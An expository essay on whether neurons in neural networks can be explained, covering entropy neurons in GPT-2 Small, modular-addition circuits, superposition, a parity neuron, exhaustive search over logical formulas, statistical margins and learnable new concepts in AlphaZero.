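The last layer of GPT-2 Small, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, contains a few neurons that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on which token the model predicts. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they improve the model's predictions. Some researchers guessed that these neurons add a constant to the model's internal state. Others found that raising these neurons' activations changed the entropy of the predictions more than raising other neurons' activations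 did, and called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how the neurons do this. GPT-2 Small represents its state at each token as a list of 768 numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. At the end, a step called layer normalisation divides them by their standard deviation. A matrix then turns them into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.

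The matrix maps about a dozen directions in this 768-dimensional space to almost zero, so whatever a neuron adds along them barely changes the scores directly. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions, but what they add still increases the standard deviation. Layer normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, which moves all the scores closer together.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron fires strongly enough for the normalisation to halve the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model still predicts the same token, but with less confidence.

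To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activation of one neuron at a time at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor in the layer normalisation constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect on the loss much smaller, and for some of them only a small fraction of the effect remained.

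If the account is right, an entropy neuron should make the model slightly worse when its prediction is correct and considerably better when it is confidently wrong. The researchers observed this in one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model becomes very confident during the repeat because it can copy what came before. When the researchers prevented the neuron from firing above its average level from the first half, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been holding the model's confidence down.

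Layer normalisation explains about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. They also acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy as a rough substitute.

A larger gap concerns the inputs. The study explains what happens when an entropy neuron fires, but an explanation in the sense used here has to predict when it fires. Disabling three components that detect repeated text greatly reduced the neuron's activation during the repeats, so it probably responds to an internal signal that the text is repeating. This evidence covers only repeated text, and a method that describes the neuron's inputs and is scored on ordinary prose might still fail today. Stolfo and colleagues made progress by studying effects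 instead, which leaves the question about inputs mostly open.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11, because the count starts again after 59. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task and found that the networks represent each number a as points on circles, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k. In some of these networks, the middle layer doubles the frequency of its input waves. The researchers established this by running the layer on every possible input, but they did not explain how its neurons do it.

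Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, opened up this layer in a network with 512 neurons. Nearly all of each neuron's input comes from a single frequency. Apart from a scaling factor and some small terms, the activation of neuron i on the inputs a and b is

activationᵢ ≈ ReLU[ cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ) ]

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and φᵢ, the neuron's phase, shifts its wave to one side. The neuron then adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The phase on the output side is almost exactly double the phase on the input side, and this regularity led to the explanation. The factor that depends on a − b affects all neurons of the same frequency equally (apart from its sign, which does not alter the result). The remaining sum over neurons is an approximation to an integral:

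∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

One way to approximate the area under a curve is to fill it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the neuron's activation times the output term, evaluated at the phase φᵢ, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles cover the whole curve.

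The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, the correct answer. A single frequency would not be enough to pick it out. The main network in the study uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, in units of 2π/59. At frequency 12, an answer that is too high by 5 gets a cosine of 0.99, while the correct answer gets 1. But if all four frequencies count equally, that wrong answer totals 0.85 and the correct one totals 4.

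Yip and colleagues measured how much their explanation shortened the computation needed to check the layer's behaviour. Without an explanation, the check requires running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The layer takes in 128 numbers and has 512 neurons, so this takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 steps, or 228 million. With the integral, the work grows only with the number of weights plus the number of input pairs. Ignoring constant factors, that is 512 × 128 + 3,481, or about 69,000 steps, which makes the check roughly 3,300 times shorter.

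The shorter proof gives a much weaker guarantee. It shows that the approximation's error, relative to the average size of the integral, is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The true error, which Yip and colleagues found by trying every input, is between 0.03 and 0.05. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding the integration, since errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel and they have no efficient way to calculate by how much.

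The integral also leaves out most neurons' weak response to a second frequency, twice their main one. It therefore implies that scores should shrink when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero. In the network, this weaker response makes up for the shrinkage, so a formula without the cosine factor fits the scores better, accounting for 98% of their variance rather than 86%. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions.

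The explanation language L changed in this case. A frequency and a phase describe most of what each neuron does, but a method that could use only phrases such as "large numbers" or "multiples of seven" would probably have found little. It helped that the task was pure mathematics and that earlier work had already found the waves. For a neuron in a language model, nobody knows in advance which branch of mathematics to try, or whether the right concept has a name yet.

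### Superposition and the choice of unit

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers most often respond by looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, instead of explaining single neurons. This approach is based on superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than it has neurons if features share neurons.

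Two neurons can represent three features. For example, French text might activate only the first neuron and legal text only the second, each with a strength of 1, while text about chess activates both with a strength of 0.7. Each neuron is then polysemantic, since the first fires on French and chess and the second on law and chess. But if the two activations are each multiplied by 0.7 and added, the sum is 0.98 for chess and 0.7 for French or legal text, so a cut-off at 0.9 detects only chess.

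In the same example, a French legal text activates both neurons with a strength of 1, so the combination gives 1.4 and wrongly indicates chess. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If thousands of features are each present in only a few texts, a network could store many more features than it has neurons, though it would make occasional errors.

In this case the explanation predicts when a direction will be active, and a neuron responds to an odd mixture of inputs because of the directions it belongs to. The directions found by Bills and colleagues scored far higher than the neurons of the same layer, which is consistent with this. The results in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with it too. Dey and colleagues compared the most important neurons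 in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with its most important principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of the network's behaviour on two measures, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret. Dey and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should not use neurons as their units.

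Later evidence from a language model is more favorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit, or small set of units, that Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the activations of all the others with averages almost fully preserved the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing those 200 almost fully destroyed it. Features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers adopted because they thought neurons were unsuitable, did not give smaller circuits.

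According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because many used the layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method identified 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions,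 changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

The two studies are compatible because they examine different kinds of network, and one compares neurons with principal components while the other compares them with sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may also have made neuron activations sparser. More importantly, a small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, which doesn't mean that a short description predicts when each of them fires. The researchers chose the 23 neurons in the Dallas example because their descriptions made sense, leaving 234 that were less clear, and they acknowledge that full circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

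Explaining directions instead of neurons may reduce the difficulty without removing it. Arora and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activations only approximately, and the part they miss has no interpretation. Some of the autoencoders' features are also polysemantic.

A neuron may be hard to explain even when every feature direction that contributes to it is clear. If its activation is a weighted sum of m features, and each feature takes ten words to describe, then a full explanation takes about 10m words and m weights. Three features would take about 30 words and three weights, while 200 would take about 2,000 words and 200 weights. Under a length budget of 50 words, the neuron with 200 features could be unexplainable. Clear directions therefore make a neuron explainable only if few features contribute to it.

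### Will the next neuron be explained too?

One could argue from these cases that researchers will also explain a neuron that puzzles them now. The argument would have some force if someone had picked four puzzling neurons at random beforehand and researchers had later explained all four. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate as equally probable at the start, would then put the probability of explaining a fifth at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.83.

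But this section includes the four cases because researchers had already explained them. Imagine 10,000 puzzling neurons in a world where researchers eventually explain 90% of them, and 10,000 in a world where they explain 1%. The first world has 9,000 successes and the second has 100, so four are easy to find in either. By the law of likelihood, four successes chosen this way are almost no evidence about which world is the real one. Failures are also harder to find, because a neuron that nobody could explain seldom gets its own paper. Even some very small networks still lack a full explanation.

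A defender of the argument could reply that different changes worked in different cases, so perhaps some change will always work. That is true if any change is allowed, because the weights already explain every neuron. But three of the four successes departed from the original standard by changing the language or the unit, or by asking about effects instead of inputs. The grid cells come closest to meeting that standard, because the cell and the question stayed the same, although researchers used a larger set of inputs.

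The cases show that people can overlook a simple rule for years, and they suggest what to vary before giving up on a neuron. To estimate how often this works, researchers would need to list unexplained neurons in advance. They could take 100 at random from those that Bills and colleagues left unexplained, set a standard for success, and apply the best current method to all of them. If it explained 30, the success rate for the whole group would probably lie between 22% and 40%. Lee and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using a random sample, although their change of prompt raised the average score only slightly.

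Even a measured success rate would probably overstate the chance of explaining the neurons that remain, because methods tend to explain the easier ones first. Suppose that 200 out of 400 unexplained neurons have an explanation that meets the standard and 200 have none, and that each new method finds half of the explanations still missing. The first method explains 100 of the 400 neurons, or 25%. The second explains 50 of the remaining 300, or 17%, and the third explains 25 of the remaining 250, or 10%. Each method explains some neurons that all earlier methods could not, but half of the original 400 will never be explained.

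## Can every explanation in a fixed language be ruled out?

Half of the 400 neurons in that example have no explanation that meets the standard, but no series of searches would show which half. A short argument can rule out every explanation at once for some neurons, and a computer can check every explanation in the language for others, if the language is simple enough.

### A neuron that fires on odd numbers

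Suppose an input can have any of ten features, such as a dog or a car in a picture. Each feature is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others. A neuron fires when the number of features present is odd, a rule called parity.

Any formula that leaves out at least one of the ten features has an accuracy of exactly 50%, the same as a coin toss. If it leaves out the car, for example, the inputs fall into pairs that are identical except that one has a car and the other doesn't. Adding the car changes the number of features from odd to even or from even to odd, so the neuron fires on exactly one input in each pair. The two inputs are equally likely and the formula predicts the same thing for both, so it is right half the time.

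This argument rules out about 10¹⁵⁴ explanations for each choice of nine features, without testing any of them. Nine features can occur in 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and a rule can predict firing or no firing for each one, which gives 2⁵¹² possible rules. The argument applies equally to logical formulas, English and computer code, as long as the rule's predictions ignore one of the features. The neuron is therefore unexplainable under a standard that allows at most nine features and requires more than 50% accuracy. If the standard allows ten, "an odd number of these features" is a perfect explanation, provided the language can express it.

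The argument also holds if a real neuron follows the rule only roughly. If a neuron matches the odd-number rule on 99% of inputs, a formula that ignores a feature matches the neuron on at most 51%. The formula agrees with the rule on 50% of inputs, and the 1% of inputs where the neuron departs from the rule can add at most one percentage point.

The argument is more sensitive to how often the features occur. If each one occurs in only 5% of inputs, 91% of inputs have one feature or none. The formula "at least one of these nine features" is then right 89% of the time, even though it leaves out the tenth.

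The choice of score matters too. When features are present half the time, "dog or car" has an accuracy of 50% but an IoU (overlap divided by union) of 3/7, or 0.43. That is more than ten times the threshold of 0.04 in Network Dissection, although knowing whether a picture has a dog or a car doesn't help predict whether the neuron fires.

A neuron that receives the ten features directly as its inputs cannot follow the odd-number rule. Suppose that eight features are absent, and that the neuron gives the dog a weight of w₁ and the car a weight of w₂. It adds a constant b and fires when the sum exceeds a cut-off c. It has to fire for a dog alone and for a car alone:

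b + w₁ > c and b + w₂ > c, so 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 2c

It must stay silent when both are absent and when both are present:

b ≤ c and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ c, so 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2c

The two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. The neuron must be beyond the first layer, counting from the point where the features appear.

One layer in between is enough. Its ten neurons can output how far the number of features present exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, or zero if it doesn't. The next neuron weights the first output by 1 and the rest alternately by −2 and 2. If three features are present, it computes 3 − 2×2 + 2×1 = 1. If four are present, it computes 4 − 2×3 + 2×2 − 2×1 = 0.

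Anyone can therefore build such a neuron to complement the planted neurons that follow simple rules. Any explanation of it with fewer than ten features is worthless, so researchers could use it to measure how often a method reports an explanation that isn't there.

### Searching among logical formulas

For most neurons, nobody knows a rule that such an argument could start from. The alternative is to check every explanation in the language. This is easy for the single concepts of Network Dissection, but much harder for the formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

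There are too many formulas to try one by one, so that study used a shortcut called beam search. It starts with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. In the last layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. One unit had the label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. With ten concepts, its explanation became a list of sports fields that excluded football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17.

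Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards every short formula outside the top ten, including any that would have become the best with one more concept added. A low score from beam search therefore doesn't prove that no good formula exists.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. Their language has three restrictions, all of which earlier work had already adopted without stating them:

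- A formula names each concept only once.
- It grows by one concept at a time, as in "((A OR B) AND C)".
- Its connectives never turn two absences into a presence, so a formula can't cover a pixel that has none of its concepts. OR, AND and AND NOT meet this condition.

These restrictions exclude some explanations that people would find simple. "A dog on grass or a cat on a sofa" joins two pairs, so it can't be built by adding one concept at a time. "A dog or a cat but not both" has to name each animal twice.

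Formulas in this language also match the odd-number rule poorly, even when they may name all ten features. Whatever comes before it, the last feature in the formula determines the prediction for half of the inputs. If the formula ends in "OR car", for example, it predicts firing whenever there is a car, which is right in about half of those cases. For inputs without a car, the rest of the formula has to match the same rule for the other nine features. Each extra feature therefore halves the greatest possible advantage over guessing. A formula can be right every time with one feature, at most 3/4 of the time with two, and at most 513 times out of 1,024 with ten.

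### How to skip most of the language

With M concepts, the number of formulas of up to three concepts is

N = M + 3M(M − 1) + 9M(M − 1)(M − 2)

The factors 3 and 9 come from the choice of connectives. The largest collection that La Rosa and Gilpin used has 1,198 concepts, which gives about 15.4 billion formulas. They assume that checking one formula takes 0.005 seconds. Checking all of them would then take about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years, for every neuron. (La Rosa and Gilpin themselves put it at 400 million hours, which doesn't fit their own count.)

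Their search avoids most of this work by calculating the highest IoU that any formula with a given beginning could reach. IoU equals

covered firing pixels / (all firing pixels + covered pixels where the neuron is silent)

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, and the search has found a formula that covers 47 of them and 10 others. Its IoU is 47/110, or 0.43. The concept "cup" covers only 4 of the firing pixels, and no two other concepts together cover more than 35. A formula of three concepts that begins with "cup" can cover at most 39 firing pixels, and the denominator is at least 100, so its IoU is at most 0.39. This is below 0.43, so the search can drop every such formula. In a language of 1,198 concepts, this one comparison rules out almost 13 million formulas.

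The calculation is harder when concepts overlap. If a pixel has exactly one label, the effect of each connective on it is certain. For pixels with several labels, the search uses upper and lower limits instead. Suppose the neuron fires on 40 such pixels in an image, the current formula covers 30 of them, and a new concept covers 20. Joined with OR, the two cover between 30 and 40 of the firing pixels. Joined with AND or AND NOT, they cover between 10 and 20. The search gets these limits from the counts alone, without comparing the two sets pixel by pixel.

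The program keeps a list of unfinished formulas and always continues with the one that has the highest upper limit on IoU. It first calculates rough limits from totals for the whole image collection. When a formula reaches the top of the list, the program calculates limits image by image before deciding whether to extend it. It also calculates the minimum IoU that each unfinished formula is certain to lead to, and drops any formula whose upper limit is below the highest of these minimums. The search ends when no formula on the list could lead to a higher IoU than the best complete formula.

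La Rosa and Gilpin prove that an upper limit is never too low, so no formula that the program drops could have beaten the one it returns. A limit may be too high, but then the program only wastes time on a poor formula. In ResNet-18, with the largest collection, the program calculated limits for about 128 million candidates per unit but had to calculate the exact IoU of only 47 on average.

If the best formula of up to three concepts has an IoU of 0.07 on those images, the neuron is unexplainable in that language at any higher threshold. The program could produce a certificate of this result by saving the partial formulas it dropped, along with their upper limits. Someone else could then confirm that the limits are correct and that the list leaves nothing out, without having to trust the search.

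### How good are the best formulas?

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 random units from each of three image networks. For ResNet-18, it took 0.08 seconds per unit with 25 concepts that never overlap, and 91 seconds with 847 such concepts. With 1,198 concepts that often overlap, it took 1.6 hours per unit, about as long as ordinary beam search. At that rate, all 512 units in the last layer of ResNet-18 would take about 34 days on one graphics card.

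They also compared the results with those of a beam search that keeps the five best formulas at each step. The averages in this table cover only the units for which the two searches returned different formulas:

| Network | Beam-search explanations that were not optimal | Average IoU from beam search | Average IoU of the best formula | Time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 | 1.6 hours |
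| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 | 1.9 hours |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 | 2.1 hours |

Beam search usually came close. For 27% of the differing explanations in DenseNet-161, 17% in ResNet-18 and 2% in AlexNet, its formula had the same IoU and differed only in how it connected the concepts.

A small difference in IoU can still change whether a unit looks explainable. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula combines the same three concepts differently, as "(white AND table) OR sink", and reaches 0.040. Beam search missed it because it had joined "table" and "sink" in an early step and couldn't undo that. With a threshold of 0.04, the unit would look unexplainable under beam search's formula and borderline under the best one.

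The best formulas score low. If a formula covers as many pixels as the neuron fires on, an IoU of 0.077 means it covers only about one in seven of the firing pixels. Beam search was not the main problem for units like these, because no formula of this kind does much better.

Part of the reason may be how researchers compare a neuron with an image. The last layers of these networks produce activations for a coarse grid of regions, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the image. Even a neuron that responds perfectly to lamps would be active over a blurred patch around each lamp, which lowers its IoU with the lamp's exact outline. A low best score therefore shows that no formula in the language matches the neuron's active pixels well, but the neuron may still follow a simple rule.

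The proof also covers only the activations included in the search, which in these tests were the highest 0.5%. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that neurons may seem impossible to interpret at their highest activations yet be interpretable at lower ones. They divide a neuron's activations into ranges and look for a separate formula for each. Showing that a neuron is unexplainable over its whole range would require a separate proof for each part of that range, or a score that takes all activations into account.

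The rise to 0.099 at length ten suggests that longer formulas might do better. But with 1,198 concepts there are about 10³⁵ formulas of length ten, and La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that their search could become infeasible for long explanations. La Rosa and colleagues point out that adding concepts can raise IoU artificially, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation.

### The hardest neurons take longest

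The search can become much slower when a unit's best IoU is below 0.04, because almost every beginning of a formula might still lead to the best one. In the example with the cup, the search could drop 13 million formulas because their IoU could be at most 0.39 and it had already found a formula with an IoU of 0.43. If the best formula found so far had an IoU of only 0.03, the search could not have dropped them on the basis of that limit.

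Neurons that fire on many unrelated things are probably the worst cases. The program computes the image-by-image limits as if the next concepts will be the ones that best match the neuron in each image, even if those concepts differ from image to image. For a neuron that fires on lamps in one image and horses in another, this assumption is far too optimistic, so the limits stay high even though no formula of three concepts comes near them.

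La Rosa and Gilpin advise against running the full search on such units. They suggest running beam search first and looking for the best formula only if the unit is interpretable, because they see little point in finding the best of many bad explanations. This is sensible for their purpose, but someone who wants to prove that a neuron is unexplainable needs the full search's guarantee for exactly the units that take the most computation.

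The proof may take less computation than their method implies, however, because it only has to show that no formula reaches the threshold s, not find the best one. From the start, the program could drop every beginning whose upper limit is below s, however poor the formulas it has found so far. This might save a lot of time with s at 0.2, but it would help less with s at 0.04, because most upper limits would probably be above that.

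Text would be harder still. The search gains much of its speed from pixels that have only one label. But if the concepts are words and the neuron has one activation per sentence, nearly every input has several labels, so the program has to rely on the wider limits for overlapping concepts.

### From a sample to all inputs

A complete search can rule out formulas only for the images in the collection. People usually want to know about all inputs of a similar kind, and a formula that does badly on the sample might do well on the rest. With 15.4 billion formulas, it would be surprising if none did worse on the sample just by chance.

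Statisticians can limit the effect of luck. Suppose that the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which an explanation correctly predicts whether the neuron fires. Someone tests one explanation on m inputs, drawn independently from the input distribution. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2mε²)

For N explanations, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. Setting 2Ne^(−2mε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

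ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2m )

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every explanation in the language is within ε of its true accuracy. The number of explanations appears only inside a logarithm, so even a vast language needs a manageable amount of data. At 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Explanations in the language | Inputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |
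| 15.4 billion formulas | 10,000 | 0.037 |
| 10³⁰⁰ texts | 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 10³⁰⁰ texts | 1,000,000 | 0.019 |

Suppose the best of the 15.4 billion formulas has an accuracy of 0.62 on 10,000 inputs. Then with 95% confidence, no formula in the language has a true accuracy above 0.657. If the threshold is 0.7, the neuron is unexplainable relative to that standard. If the best formula had scored 0.68, the upper limit would be 0.717, and the result would be inconclusive. Testing on about 34,000 inputs would reduce the margin between the measured accuracy and the upper limit to 0.02, which might settle it.

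Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds of this kind for several scores. They observe that explaining a neuron is like machine learning in reverse. A researcher explaining a neuron looks for a human label that matches part of a network, whereas training fits a network to human labels. The theory that predicts how well a trained network will do on new data can therefore predict the same for an explanation.

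Yan and colleagues use their bounds to support positive claims. If a method picks the concept with the highest score on the sample, that concept's true score is at most 2ε below the best concept's. The margin is 2ε because the sample may overrate the chosen concept and underrate the best one, each by up to ε. The same theorem can also show that a neuron has no explanation, although they don't use it that way. If every concept scores below s − ε on the sample, then with the stated confidence every concept's true score is below s. The margin here is only ε because the claim doesn't depend on which concept is best.

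This is an advantage because the best-scoring concept can change with the sample of images. Yan and colleagues ran Network Dissection 100 times per neuron, each time on a random resample of the same images. In ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label ranked first in 79% of runs on average. In a newer network, ConvNeXt-Base, it ranked first in only 28%. This instability makes it hard to name the right concept for such a neuron, but it might not prevent someone from showing that all concepts score badly.

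### What the margin depends on

Yan and colleagues state that the guarantee requires a finite language, a score between 0 and 1, and inputs drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about. Researchers must also fix the language before they look at the sample. If they add a concept because it fits the sample, the formula no longer counts all the concepts they could have added.

Pixels from the same image are not independent. If one pixel belongs to a dog, its neighbours probably do too. So 10,000 images provide closer to 10,000 independent inputs than to the many millions of pixels they contain.

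Accuracy gives the narrowest margins, but it is a poor score for neurons that rarely fire. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron fires on 5% of inputs and a concept is present in 0.1% of them. The concept has an accuracy of 0.95 because the neuron is silent and the concept absent on most inputs, but its IoU is 0.018. The explanation "never fires" would also have an accuracy of 0.95, so hardly any such neuron could be unexplainable by accuracy unless the threshold were close to 1.

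IoU avoids this problem but needs far more data. Only inputs on which the neuron fires or the explanation predicts firing affect the score, so Yan and colleagues replace m with the number of those inputs. Suppose the neuron fires on 0.5% of inputs and the explanation predicts firing on a different 0.5%. Then only about 100 of 10,000 inputs count, and the margin for the 15.4 billion formulas grows from 0.037 to 0.37. A margin that wide is useless when the best scores are around 0.08. Reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 14 million independent inputs.

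### Why the same method fails for English

The 10³⁰⁰ texts in the table are all the possible sequences of sixty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Most are nonsense, but it is safe to count them because a language with fewer texts would only have a smaller margin. The calculation assumes a fixed predictor that always turns a given text into the same predictions. Allowing ten predictors would multiply the number of explanations by ten, which barely changes the margin.

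A million inputs reduce the margin for all these texts to 0.019, and activations on that many inputs are easy to record. But the margin only describes how far each text's score on the sample may be from its true score. Showing that no text reaches the threshold also requires knowing that none of them scores well on the sample, and there are far too many to test.

Testing a random sample of texts doesn't solve this. If a million random texts all score below the threshold, one can be 95% confident that at most about three texts in a million reach it. Out of 10³⁰⁰ texts, that could still be 3 × 10²⁹⁴, and a single one would be enough to explain the neuron.

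La Rosa and Gilpin can skip most formulas because they know that OR never removes a pixel and AND never adds one. In English, one more word can change a predictor's answer for any input. "Animals" and "animals made of plastic", for example, begin the same way but describe almost entirely different pictures. A search could skip all texts with the same beginning only if someone could prove a limit on what the predictor would do with every possible ending. The predictor is usually another large neural network, so proving this would require understanding well how a neural network works.

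## Does the verdict depend on the language and the reader?

English is much harder to search than a language of logical formulas, but people can also express more in it. If a neuron fires when an odd number of ten features are present, saying so in English explains it completely. Logical formulas that name each feature only once do hardly better than guessing on this neuron. Without that restriction, a formula can list every combination of features that makes the neuron fire, but there are 512 combinations, with ten conditions each. Shorter formulas exist, but a theorem V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 implies that any formula made of AND, OR and NOT must mention features at least 10² = 100 times.

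The word "odd" makes the difference. Perhaps other neurons seem unexplainable only because nobody has found the right word for them yet.

### A word for every neuron

If the explanation language L admits any word that someone defines, no neuron is unexplainable, regardless of how neurons behave. For any neuron, we can define "blick" as an input on which it fires, and "It fires on blicks" is then a perfect explanation. The same trick works for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, though it requires 307,200 new words.

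A reader can't use the word "blick", because the only way to find out whether a new input is a blick is to run the network. The explanation is short only because its content is in the definition of "blick", which is as long as the list of weights.

One remedy is to count definitions towards the length budget, dividing each definition's length among the neurons it helps explain. Suppose the budget is an average of 20 words per neuron, and a new word takes 60 words to define. If the word explains only one neuron, that neuron's explanation takes 61 words, far over the budget. If it explains four, each explanation counts as 16 words, 15 from the definition and one for the word itself. "Blick" never fits the budget, because even if all the neurons in GPT-2 XL shared the network's weights as one definition, each neuron's share would be about 4,900 numbers.

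This remedy has the odd consequence that whether a neuron has an explanation depends partly on its neighbours, because a new word may be worth adding only if several neurons' explanations require it.

### What a new word has to earn

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers do need new words, because machines and humans form different concepts. But they wouldn't accept "blick". They think a successful word is general enough for people to reuse and specific enough to be informative. People would almost never reuse a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. The learner must also be able to grasp the concept, and the word should combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

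These conditions suggest three tests for a word that explains a neuron. First, people who have seen labelled examples should be able to sort new inputs without access to the neuron. If half of 20 new inputs make the neuron fire, someone who guessed would get at least 18 right about once in 5,000 attempts, so a score that high is unlikely to be luck. Second, the word should help to explain other neurons. Third, it should work on inputs that differ from the examples, since a learner who has seen only photographs may have picked up something that fails on drawings. "Odd" passes easily, since children learn it from a few examples and can then apply it to anything they can count.

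If explanations have a length limit, whether a neuron counts as unexplainable can depend on the language's vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but point out that the longer descriptions would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. "Doomscrolling" is one word, and "compulsively reading bad news on a phone" is seven. Under a three-word limit, a neuron that fires on accounts of this habit may have been unexplainable until somebody coined the term.

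*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that whether a unit appears polysemantic depends partly on the human concepts it is compared with. The paper examines how a sparse autoencoder represents the first letters of tokens. Each letter has a "node", which holds a set of tokens. Depending on the letter, the node also held 25% to 90% of the tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3% to 27% of those with it in neither first nor second place. If such a node is compared with the concept "begins with b", it contains many strays, but many of them fit the concept "has a b near the start".

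A broader concept can also score higher just because the test sample has equal numbers of tokens from each group, which doesn't penalise descriptions that are too broad. On such a sample, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and the first letter only 0.56. Descriptions that use a newly added word therefore need the same checks as any others.

### Chess concepts without names

People can learn some machine concepts that nobody has named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

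Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it rated highest with worse ones it had explored. They then searched for directions along which activations were higher at each step of the highest-rated continuation than in the worse ones, and treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

The next stage tested whether each concept could be taught, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also wanted concepts that were new to humans, so they kept only those they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed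 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which left fewer than two in every hundred candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

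| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

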